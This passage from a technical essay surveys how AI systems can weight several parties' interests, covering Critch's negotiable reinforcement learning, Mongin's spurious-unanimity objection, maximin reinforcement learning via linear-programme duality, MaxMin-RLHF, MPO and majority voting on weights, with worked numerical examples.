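If the taxi can randomise, (1, 1) is no longer Pareto-optimal, because choosing (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) otherwise gives each neighbourhood 1.2 on average. Critch and Russell prove that when a system can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best for some weights, though it may tie with others, as an even mixture of P and Q does. With mixing allowed, the achievable lists of expected utilities form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents. A flat surface can touch this shape at any Pareto-optimal point without cutting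 into it, and the slope of the surface gives the weights. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* uses a similar surface to prove Harsanyi's result.

The random taxi still leaves one neighbourhood with nothing on any given day. Peng and colleagues therefore score each run separately, as Fan and colleagues do, and the Nash product then selects (1, 1). This requires the taxi to keep track of what it has already delivered, because after its first ride it is in the same place as before but should now leave. In another of their examples, a system has collected (0, 10) and can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). On its own, (1, 1) has the higher product, but the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), so adding (10, 0) is much better.

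Weights of zero can lead the system to select a dominated policy. Suppose the three-party example also includes a policy with utilities of 10, 2 and 0, which P dominates. If A has all the weight, both policies score 10 and the system may select the dominated one. This can't happen when every weight is positive, because a dominating policy then always has a higher weighted sum. Critch and Russell allow zero weights in their result, which doesn't quite fit their strict definition of Pareto-optimality, although it does fit the looser one in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If the system mixes a finite number of policies, designers can insist on positive weights without excluding any Pareto-optimal mixture, because each one is the best for some set of positive weights.

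### When the parties have different beliefs

So far we have assumed that the parties agree on what each policy would lead to. When they disagree, fixed weights can leave every party worse off by its own estimate.

Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

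A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this deal. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever colour it is. Below that range Bob gets the whole cake, and above it Alice does. Even at a threshold, where the robot could use the colour to break the tie, one of them expects at most 20.

Andrew Critch derived the rule that a Pareto-optimal policy must follow in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. For two parties, the derivation goes as follows:

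1. Because the system can mix policies, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. E₁ is the average according to party 1's beliefs, and E₂ is the average according to party 2's.
2. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as party 1 believes and the system's goal is U₁. If it lands on 2, the same holds for party 2. The system's expected utility in this imaginary problem is exactly the sum in step 1.
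3. A Pareto-optimal policy is therefore an optimal policy for a single, ordinary problem, in which the system doesn't know how the coin landed.
4. The system learns about the coin by Bayes' rule. After a series of observations o and its own actions a, the probability that the coin landed on party j is proportional to wⱼ × Pⱼ(o | a), where Pⱼ(o | a) is the probability that party j had given to those observations if the system took those actions.

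At each step the system thus chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, action] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, action].

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) present the same result and test it. The system uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well that party will do, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

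Suppose two parties start with equal weights and the system will see either a red or a blue signal. Party 1 gives red a probability of 0.9 and party 2 gives it 0.3.

| Signal | Party 1 | Party 2 | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Blue | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125 and 0.875 |

Before the signal, each party expects its own weight to rise. Party 1 expects its weight afterwards to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69, and party 2 also expects its own weight to average about 0.69.

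In the three-party example, a few signals can have a large effect because the policy changes at thresholds, even if the signals have nothing to do with the utilities. Suppose the weights start equal, M gives red a probability of 0.9, and A and B each give it 0.3. Before any signal, the system selects P. One red signal raises M's weight to 0.6, and the system switches to Q. A second red signal, which every party regards as independent of the first, raises M's weight to about 0.82, and the system switches to R.

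Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a small grid with two goals, one for each party. Party 1 believed that the agent's moves always succeeded, and party 2 believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for party 2's goal. After eight successes, party 2's weight relative to party 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards party 1's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Party 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

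### Would the losers keep to the agreement?

Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing party would expect to receive as the run went on. Party 2's expectations fell sharply when the agent turned away, and party 1's collapsed after the first failed move. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment had no real parties, so it doesn't show how people would react, but it is easy to see why they might be tempted. If the cake is green, Alice gets nothing, whereas a simple split would have given her half. Critch and Russell say that such agreements could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to honour them once they know who has won.

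A smaller bet would be easier to honour, so the agreement would be more likely to last. If the robot settles the bet only half the time and otherwise splits the cake, each person expects 23.5 instead of 27, but the loser gets 10 on average instead of nothing. By their own beliefs this arrangement isn't Pareto-optimal, because both expect more from the full bet.

Equal starting weights may not be acceptable even at the outset. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is still 90% sure it will be green. With equal weights, a green cake reduces Alice's weight to about 0.31, just below the threshold, so the robot still gives all of it to Bob. Alice expects 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 she would get from a split. But if she claims to be only 50% sure of red, her weight after a green cake is about 0.36 and the robot splits it. She still gets all of a red cake, so her true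 expectation rises to 26. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists both fallback options and honest reporting as unsolved problems.

The rule also gives Alice's interests less weight because she was wrong about a colour. This is morally odd, since her mistake doesn't make her interests less important. Some parties, such as infants and many animals, have no beliefs about the system's observations. The system's designers or the parties' proxies would have to invent forecasts for them, and a poor forecast would reduce the party's weight. Using the same forecast for all such parties would be safer.

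### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to the split, but at least one of them is mistaken about the bet's value. If the true probability of a red cake is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, a total of 30, while splitting gives a total of 40. Alice does better with the bet only if p is above 2/3, and Bob only if p is below 1/3.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this sort of agreement has no moral weight. In his example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but for contradictory reasons. Mongin holds that a planner needs reasons for a decision and must take them from the people concerned.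 When those reasons conflict, the planner has no reason to follow the shared preference and no reason to go against it.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of supporters and opponents of an amendment who both favour a two-thirds majority rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

Such cases are not rare. Under the standard theory of rational choice that Mongin uses, if two people have different beliefs and disagree about which of two outcomes is better, they agree on infinitely many pairs of options for opposite reasons. This is a serious problem for Harsanyi's approach. Mongin had earlier proved that if a planner must have a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, and must respect every unanimous preference, then under certain technical conditions the planner has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's utilities.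 With the stronger version of the Pareto principle, no planner can meet the requirements. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a related result for a wider class of preferences.

Critch's rule avoids the impossibility because the system never adopts a single set of beliefs for judging everyone's prospects. The rule keeps the Pareto principle, which Mongin would rather give up. Mongin considers restricting the principle to cases in which people agree about both the probabilities and the utilities. This would also remove the impossibility, but he doubts that even agreement about probabilities is always binding.

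He illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, and both say no. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said yes, since the other person probably drew black too. So both must have drawn white, and the observer should conclude that the number is even, the opposite of what both people believe. For a system with several parties, this is a reason to have them share what they know before anyone uses their disagreement as a basis for bets. Critch's result assumes they have already done so and still disagree.

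More recent work looks for other ways to weaken the principle. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious agreement can arise even when people share the same range of plausible beliefs, and it proposes a rule under which society keeps every combination of those beliefs under consideration. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) adds that a decision-maker might reasonably distrust experts even on a value they all accept if they disagree widely about probabilities.

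Whether Mongin's objection succeeds against Critch depends on what the agreement is for. Mongin asks what a planner should do for other people, while Critch is concerned with parties, such as two nations, that might build rival AI systems if they can't agree on a shared one. If they will sign only an agreement that contains a bet, the bet may be worth accepting to avoid a race between them. That defence doesn't extend to those who don't sign it, such as children or animals. For them the designer is in the position of Mongin's planner, and fixed weights with the best available forecast are easier to defend.

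### Should the system combine preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should not aim to maximise people's combined preferences, even when everyone agrees on the facts. It proposes that developers instead train each system to follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road.

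They argue in part that the preferences developers collect often don't measure welfare. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but that ignores the copyright holders' claims. Similarly, if most of the people who label training data are insensitive to some form of discrimination, giving their judgements equal weight will produce a harmful system. A defender of weighted sums can accept all of this. Harsanyi's theorem concerns the utilities of everyone affected, so a developer who ignores the copyright holders has left out some of the parties, and one who relies on bad labels has measured the utilities wrongly.

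Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people may be unable to rank some options, in which case no single utility function describes them, and that comparisons between people are harder still. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work that partly answers the first objection by allowing a person to have several utility functions. The person prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Suppose A can't decide whether P is worth 10 or 7. With equal weights, P's total is then 17 or 14, compared with 15 for Q and 12 for R. The system can conclude that P and Q are both better than R, but it can't rank P against Q and has to ask someone or use another rule. The theorem doesn't solve the problem of comparisons between people.

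Their practical objections mainly concern a single system that runs the world for humanity's benefit. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial system, and that such a system would concentrate an alarming amount of power. These are strong reasons against that project, but much weaker ones against a household robot or a health programme with a dozen groups of patients. Critch's framework also doesn't need benevolent developers, because it starts with self-interested parties who bargain over the weights. This bargaining is close to the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

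They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome, probably rightly. But norms usually permit more than one course of action, so the system still has to choose. The two approaches can work together. If the parties agree that nobody may get less than 3, the rule excludes P, and an equal-weight sum then selects Q. If M's representatives secured a guarantee of 4 instead, only R would be left.

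## Training a policy to maximise the lowest utility

Learning a maximin policy from experience is harder than checking which of three listed policies guarantees everyone at least 4, because ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise a minimum directly.

### Why the minimum can't serve as the reward

Ordinary methods rely on splitting a return into the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state onwards. This lets the system judge an action by its immediate reward and an estimate of the next state's value. A weighted sum of the parties' returns splits in the same way, but the minimum of their returns doesn't, because the party that is worst off at this step may not be worst off over the whole run.

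Suppose a system acts twice, without discounting. It can serve party 1 and then party 2, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or it can give both parties 0.4 each time. The totals are (1, 1) for taking turns and (0.8, 0.8) for the alternative, so maximin favours taking turns. But if the designer trained the system on the lower of the two rewards at each step, taking turns would earn 0 in total and the alternative would earn 0.8, so the system would learn not to take turns.

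### A linear programme over visits

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by choosing how often the system takes each action instead of choosing a policy directly. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the system takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. Party i's return is then

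vᵢ = Σ d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Each return is now a linear function of the visit frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints:

1. Introduce a number c to stand for the lowest return, and maximise c.
2. Require every party's return to be at least c. The largest c that satisfies this is the highest achievable minimum.
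3. Require the visits to balance. For each state s′, Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) d(s, a), which means that the system can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there.
4. Require every d(s, a) to be zero or more.

The solution gives a policy that, in state s, takes action a with probability d(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. Standard software can solve such a programme, but only if the designer already knows every reward and transition probability. For a system that has to learn them, Park and colleagues use the programme's dual.

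### The weights that maximin implies

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with one variable for each constraint of the original. When the original has a solution, both programmes reach the same best value. Here the constraint for party i supplies a weight wᵢ, and the balance constraint for state s supplies a value v(s). The dual minimises Σ μ(s) v(s), subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action,

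with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the weights are fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the weighted sum, and its solution is the best weighted sum that any policy can achieve. Since the dual also chooses the weights, it follows that

highest achievable minimum = the best achievable weighted sum, under the weights that make that best sum as small as possible.

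A weighted average of the parties' returns is never below the lowest return, so the highest achievable weighted average is at least as large as the highest achievable minimum, whatever the weights. By duality, some weights make the two equal. These are the implied weights, and they are positive only for parties who receive the lowest return under the maximin policy.

In the three-party example, putting all the weight on M gives P a score of 1, Q a score of 3 and R a score of 4. The best of these, 4, is also the maximin value. No weights can bring the best score lower, because R scores 4 under all of them. Because R gives every party the same utility, any weights that give M at least two-thirds also make 4 the best score. If R gave A and B even slightly more than 4, all the implied weight would have to fall on M.

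Rescaling the utilities changes the implied weights. On the 0-to-1 scale, where P is (1, 1, 0), Q is (1/3, 1, 2/3) and R is (0, 0, 1), the weights are 1/2 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 for M. Because B's weight is zero, two mixtures tied under maximin even though they gave B very different utilities.

### What remains for voters to decide

Voters can't set the weights under plain maximin, because the calculation determines them. If voters fixed the weights, the system would maximise a weighted sum instead. They could still decide which parties to include, choose the exponent p of a power mean, or set scaling factors that multiply each party's utility before the system takes the minimum.

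Scaling factors give voters a lot of control. Park and colleagues point out that varying them can trace out the Pareto-optimal outcomes, provided the point where the scaled returns are equal is itself Pareto-optimal. For example, dividing each party's utility by what Q gives that party selects Q, because the lowest scaled value is then 1 under Q, 1/3 under P and 2/3 under R.

But a scaling factor works in the opposite direction to a weight, so someone who wants to give a party more priority has to lower its factor. Raising M's factor has the same effect as M exaggerating its utilities, which made maximin abandon R, M's favourite. If a ballot called these factors "weights", many people would vote against their own wishes.

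### Equal weights that leave one party with nothing

The implied weights alone are not enough to find the maximin policy. Park and colleagues show this with an example that has one state and three actions, which give two parties rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the parties' weights are w and 1 − w, the best weighted reward per step is the largest of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. This maximum is smallest when w is 1/2, so the implied weights are equal.

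With equal weights, each of the first two actions scores 1.5 and the third scores 1. A deterministic policy that is optimal for these weights therefore repeats one of the first two actions forever, which leaves one party with 0. The maximin policy chooses between those two actions with equal probability, which gives each party an average of 1.5 per step. Both policies have the same weighted sum, so maximising that sum does not favour either one.

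To recover the mixture, Park and colleagues add a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The probability of each action then rises smoothly with its score, so actions with equal scores are equally likely. In this case, each of the first two actions has probability 1 / (2 + e^(−1/(2α))).

| α | Action (3, 0) | Action (0, 3) | Action (1, 1) | Each party's average per step |
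|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | 1.498 |
| Approaching 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |

The bonus determines which policy the system follows, but that policy may be wasteful. Suppose P, Q and R are three actions with the 0-to-1 values above. As α approaches 0, the bonus selects the most random of the mixtures that tie under maximin, which is about 39% P, 32% Q and 29% R. This gives B about 0.71, although another of the tied mixtures would raise that to 1 without giving A or M less. Adding a small multiple of the total, as before, would prevent this.

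### Learning the weights from experience

Park and colleagues build these results into a model-free algorithm, meaning one that learns from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, and train an estimate of the weighted return that each action will bring, including the entropy bonus.
2. Make 20 copies of the estimate. For each copy, change the weights slightly at random and carry out one training update.
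3. Fit a linear relation between the changed weights and the best returns that the copies predict. Its slope shows which change in the weights lowers the best return fastest.
4. Move the weights a small step in that direction, keep them non-negative with a sum of 1, and discard the copies.
5. Update the main estimate with the new weights and repeat from step 2.

The tests compare this method with two others. One maximises the equal-weight sum. The other, labelled "direct minimum" in the table, keeps a separate estimate for each objective and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest.

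| Problem | New method | Equal-weight sum | Direct minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of item in a maze | 0.96 and 2.88 | 0.76 and 2.56 | 0.64 and 0.60 |
| Sea otters and their prey | 27 and 38 | 4 and 87 | 22 and 29 |
| Traffic lights, worst of four roads | −1,455 | −2,397 | −1,837 |

The maze provides little evidence about fairness, because one policy can collect every item and is therefore best under all three objectives. It provides more evidence about the speed of learning. The direct minimum starts with estimates of zero, and the lowest stays there until the system happens to collect both types of item, which is rare early in training.

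In the otter problem, maximising the sum yields a total of 91 but leaves one species with 4. The new method raises the minimum to 27 but lowers the total by 26. At the traffic lights, four times as many cars arrived from the north and south as from the east and west. The learned weights averaged 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west, so an engineer can also use them to see which roads limit the result. Learning the weights took 1.1 times as long as ordinary training in the traffic problem and 5.1 times as long in the otter problem. The simulations are small, and the comparison methods are simple.

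*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper from largely the same group, treats training as a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the weighted sum and the other chooses the weights to lower it. It proves that the policy itself approaches the solution as training goes on, while many methods for such games guarantee this only for the average of all the policies tried. This matters in a case like (3, 0) and (0, 3), where training could swing between favouring one party and favouring the other, and a designer who stopped it at the wrong moment would deploy an unfair policy.

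### Fairness on average and fairness in each run

Maximising the lowest expected return, as Park and colleagues do, doesn't guarantee that any single run is fair. In their one-state case with a discount factor of 0.9, several policies have equal or nearly equal expected returns but very different results in practice.

| Policy | Expected returns | Returns in an actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Choose (3, 0) or (0, 3) by one coin toss and keep to it | 15 and 15 | 30 for one party, 0 for the other |
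| Toss a coin at every step | 15 and 15 | Usually within 3 or 4 of 15 |
| Alternate, starting with (3, 0) | 15.8 and 14.2 | 15.8 and 14.2 |
| Always take (1, 1) | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

The visit-frequency method produces a policy that tosses the coin at every step, so luck partly evens out within a run. It doesn't produce the alternating policy, which has to remember its last action. Alternating gives a slightly lower minimum expected utility, but a designer who cares about the outcome of each run would prefer it.

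The direct minimum in the tests above is designed to raise the average of each run's lowest utility, so it aims at fairness within each run. That average can never exceed the lowest of the parties' average utilities, which is the target of Park and colleagues' method. The tests scored both methods on this second target.

Fairness in each run is also much harder to compute. Suppose items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 arrive in that order, and the system must give each one to one of two parties. If only expected returns matter, it can toss a coin for each item, and each party expects 15. To make the actual totals equal, it must give 8 and 7 to one party and the rest to the other. Giving each item to whoever has less so far ends with 17 and 13, so the system has to plan ahead. With forty items, there are about a trillion ways to divide them.

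Fan and colleagues prove that when the designer scores each run separately by the Nash product, finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough for a table to list every state and action. The Nash product of expected returns is much easier to maximise, because its logarithm is a concave function of the visit frequencies and standard convex optimisation applies. Expected returns are therefore the practical choice in large problems, even where the parties would prefer a fair result in every run.

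### MaxMin-RLHF

Language models raise the same problem with groups of users as the parties. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, were early to apply maximin to them. They first show what goes wrong with a single reward function. For each group, they define the alignment gap as the difference between the score of the model that suits that group best and the score of the model that ordinary training produces, both judged by the group's own reward function. They prove that

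gap ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the data. With two groups that supply 80% and 20% of the data, this lower limit is four times as high for the minority.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is a strong name for it. Any single model that serves groups with different preferences, including one trained by maximin, will usually fall short of what each group would choose for itself. The formula is more useful for showing which groups bear the loss under ordinary training.

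The method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the reward function that best predicts their choices, refits each reward function to the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. It then trains the language model. At every update, it finds the group with the lowest estimated reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

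The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Training with a single reward function produced positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced ones that were both positive and short.

The second test used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. As the ratio of the larger group to the smaller went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward function's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original, on three sets of preferences.

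| Preference set and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, larger group | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1, smaller group | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2, larger group | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2, smaller group | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3, larger group | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 3, smaller group | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The larger group apparently lost very little under maximin. In a few other comparisons the majority did slightly better with a single reward, such as 58.1 to 57.8 on the third set where the groups were split 6:1. Each figure comes from only 50 test prompts, so chance could easily shift it by seven points, but the smaller group's advantage in the 10:1 column appears in all three sets.

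The comparison may still overstate the method's benefit. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its reward functions from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the smaller group's advantage is between two and eight points.

### Combining separately trained models

MaxMin-RLHF is also expensive, because it needs several reward functions and then a long run of reinforcement learning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid the second stage. They start with a separate model for each preference and combine them:

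probability of a response ∝ π₁^λ₁ × π₂^λ₂ × … ,

where πₖ is the probability that model k gives to the response and the λs are weights that add up to 1. To find the λs they use the same identity as Park and colleagues, so these are implied weights too.

Suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, and another gives them 4%, 32% and 64%. With weights of 1/2 each, the combined probabilities are 25%, 50% and 25%. The second response, which has a moderate probability under both models, becomes the most likely. Choosing one of the two models at random would produce it 32% of the time.

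Wang and colleagues adjust the rewards before taking the minimum, so that a group with low rewards for every response doesn't determine the result alone, as Z did. The adjustment cancels any constant added to a group's rewards, but it also changes what the method maximises. Each group's own model now gives it a score of exactly 0, penalty included, and any other model gives it a lower score. Maximising the lowest score therefore means minimising the largest shortfall from the best a group could have had. This is the minimax regret rule, which selects P in the three-party example, whereas maximin selects R. MPO is therefore not a way to help the worst-off in absolute terms with less computation.

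In their main test, they trained separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare the combined model with the original. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates, in per cent, with a weak and a strong penalty for departing from the original model. Reward Soups, an earlier method, averages the separate models with equal weights.

| Method | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
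|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |

MPO has the highest minimum in both columns, but with the weak penalty every method made the model worse than the original on at least one of the three qualities. The humorous model's weight there was close to zero, because the harmless model already scored well enough on humour. B's weight was zero on the 0-to-1 scale for a similar reason. MPO also has to keep all the separate models in memory, and adding a preference means recalculating the weights.

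### Small and badly modelled groups

Maximin can protect a minority group only as well as the system has modelled that group's preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) compared MaxMin-RLHF, for minorities of different sizes, with their own method, which, like that of Zhong and colleagues, uses everybody's data to learn what the groups have in common. A maximin model trained on the true rewards had an average minority score of 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics problems.

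| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not given | not given | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing data helps most when the minority is small. In the mathematics test, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed reasoning, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the method that shares data once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This is probably because the minority then had enough data of its own, and the shared part of the model pulled the minority's estimate towards the majority's.

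The system also has to identify which group is worst off. The number of samples required by Mukherjee and colleagues' guarantee grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the number by about sixteen. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, since confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off should lower the minimum utility only slightly. Zhong and colleagues' bound on the loss, for a somewhat different method, does not include Δ.

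A systematically wrong reward model can do more damage than a noisy one. Suppose the model for B wrongly assigns a utility of 0.5 to P, Q and R alike. B then appears to be the worst-off party under every policy, so the minimum is always 0.5 and maximin ranks all three equally. Every MaxMin-RLHF update would try to raise B's reward, and any apparent progress would come from errors in B's model. A weighted sum would be unaffected, because the same 0.5 would enter every total. Designers can guard against this by testing each group's reward function on held-out comparisons and by watching for a group that remains worst off however the policy changes.

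### Softening the minimum

*APPA* (2026) makes a related criticism of MaxMin-RLHF and of group-robust preference optimisation, another method that concentrates on the worst-off group. Both update the model for one group at a time, without using what the others could contribute. This is less one-sided over many updates, because the groups take turns being worst off, and each group's share of the updates is roughly its implied weight. But training can be jerky, particularly when noise keeps changing which group appears to be worst off. APPA gives every group some weight at each step and adapts the weights during training. The paper claims that this improves both the average result and the worst-off group's result.

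A common way to spread the weight is to replace the minimum with a soft minimum,

S(u) = −(1/k) · ln( (e^(−k·u₁) + … + e^(−k·uₙ)) / n ),

which approaches the average as k approaches 0 and the lowest utility as k grows. A small gain to party i counts in proportion to e^(−k·uᵢ). Under policy Q, with k = 1, M has about 91% of the weight, and A and B have about 4.5% each. If errors in the estimates briefly make A look worse off than M, the weights shift gradually instead of jumping from one party to the other.

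Among the unmixed policies in the three-party example, the soft minimum selects P when k is below about 0.12, Q when k is between 0.12 and about 1, and R when k is higher. So k has much the same effect as the exponent p of a power mean. However, the soft minimum's ranking can change when the unit of utility changes, but not when the same constant is added to everyone's utility, while the opposite is true of a power mean. For example, the soft minimum with k = 0.5 selects Q, but it selects R if every utility in the table is ten times as large. A vote on k, like a vote on weights, therefore needs a fixed unit.

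## Setting the weights by majority vote

Once the designer has fixed the units, voters can set the weights. Rosenfeld and Xu say the planner who chooses the weights may be a real body or an imaginary one that represents society's preferences. An electorate can replace the planner, but someone has to write the question that voters answer.

### What the ballot asks

There are at least four possible questions:

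- What should every party's weight be? With n parties, each voter supplies n − 1 numbers, since the last weight is whatever remains.
- What should one party's weight be? The ballot then needs a rule for dividing the rest.
- What should the exponent p of a power mean be?
- Which policy should the system follow?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want people's input to an AI system to be natural to give, informative about their values and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically, for example, would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about anyone's values. A ballot on weights is usable because the weights go straight into the objective. It is less natural and less informative, because the policy changes only when a weight crosses a threshold, and voters who haven't seen the policies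 can't know where the thresholds are.

A ballot on policies is easier to answer if it shows what each party would get. But a real system has too many possible policies to list, and a policy may no longer be suitable when circumstances change, though weights would still apply. A short list, such as the portfolios of Kim and colleagues, makes the vote manageable but gives power to whoever compiles it. In a ballot on p, voters choose a single number that sets how much priority the worse-off should have, whoever they are. Few voters, however, could explain how p = −1 differs from p = −3.

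In the three-party example, all four ballots end in the same tie between P and Q if A, B and M have one vote each and know which policy each answer leads to. The form of the ballot matters more when voters have views about the weights themselves, or when there are so many policies that any small change in the weights alters the outcome.

### One weight and the median voter

When an odd number of voters choose a single number and their preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's best point beats every other point in a majority vote. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has one best point on a line and likes points less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black published this theorem in 1948, and Miller (2014) sets it out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

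Suppose five voters want M's weight to be 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. The median is 0.45. If someone proposes a higher weight, the voters at 0, 0.2 and 0.45 vote against it because it is further from the weights they prefer. If someone proposes a lower weight, the voters at 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8 vote against it for the same reason. Either way, 0.45 gets at least three of the five votes. If the voter at 0.8 asked for 1 instead, the result would be the same.

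With an even number of voters, there may be no single winner. If a sixth voter wants 0.9, no proposal can beat any weight between 0.45 and 0.6, so none of those weights wins outright. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the system switches from P to Q at 1/2, so the vote would not settle whether the system chooses P or Q.

The three parties themselves have the same difficulty for a different reason. A prefers any weight on M below 1/2, which gives A 10, and M prefers any weight above 2/3, which gives M 4. B gets 6 at any weight below 2/3 and 4 above it, so B is the median voter but is indifferent between P and Q. If the system takes the median of the three voters' numbers, and A writes 0 and M writes 1, B's number becomes the weight. B gets 6 by writing either 0.3 or 0.6, but 0.3 gives A 10 and M 1, while 0.6 gives A 6 and M 3.

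If the parties vote on pairs of proposals instead, P and Q tie, and the tie-break decides between them. A rule that keeps the existing weights in a tie favours P if the system started with equal weights. A coin toss gives A an average of 8 and M an average of 2. Neither tie-break depends on how much A and M stand to gain.

### How a vote on one weight can cycle

Black's theorem requires single-peaked preferences over the weight, but people care about the outcomes they get from it. Suppose the system can follow policies F, G and H instead of P, Q and R, and A and B again share whatever weight M doesn't have.

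| M's weight | Policy | A gets | B gets | M gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | F | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Between 1/3 and 0.6 | G | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Above 0.6 | H | 6 | 3 | 6 |

As M's weight rises, M's utility rises and the combined utility of A and B falls. But A's share of that combined utility falls and then rises, so A prefers both a low and a high weight to one in the middle. B and M prefer G to F, A and M prefer H to G, and A and B prefer F to H. This is a majority cycle, even though the voters are choosing a single number. A designer who wants to rely on Black's theorem should therefore check how each party's utility changes as the weight changes.

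### Three weights and no winner

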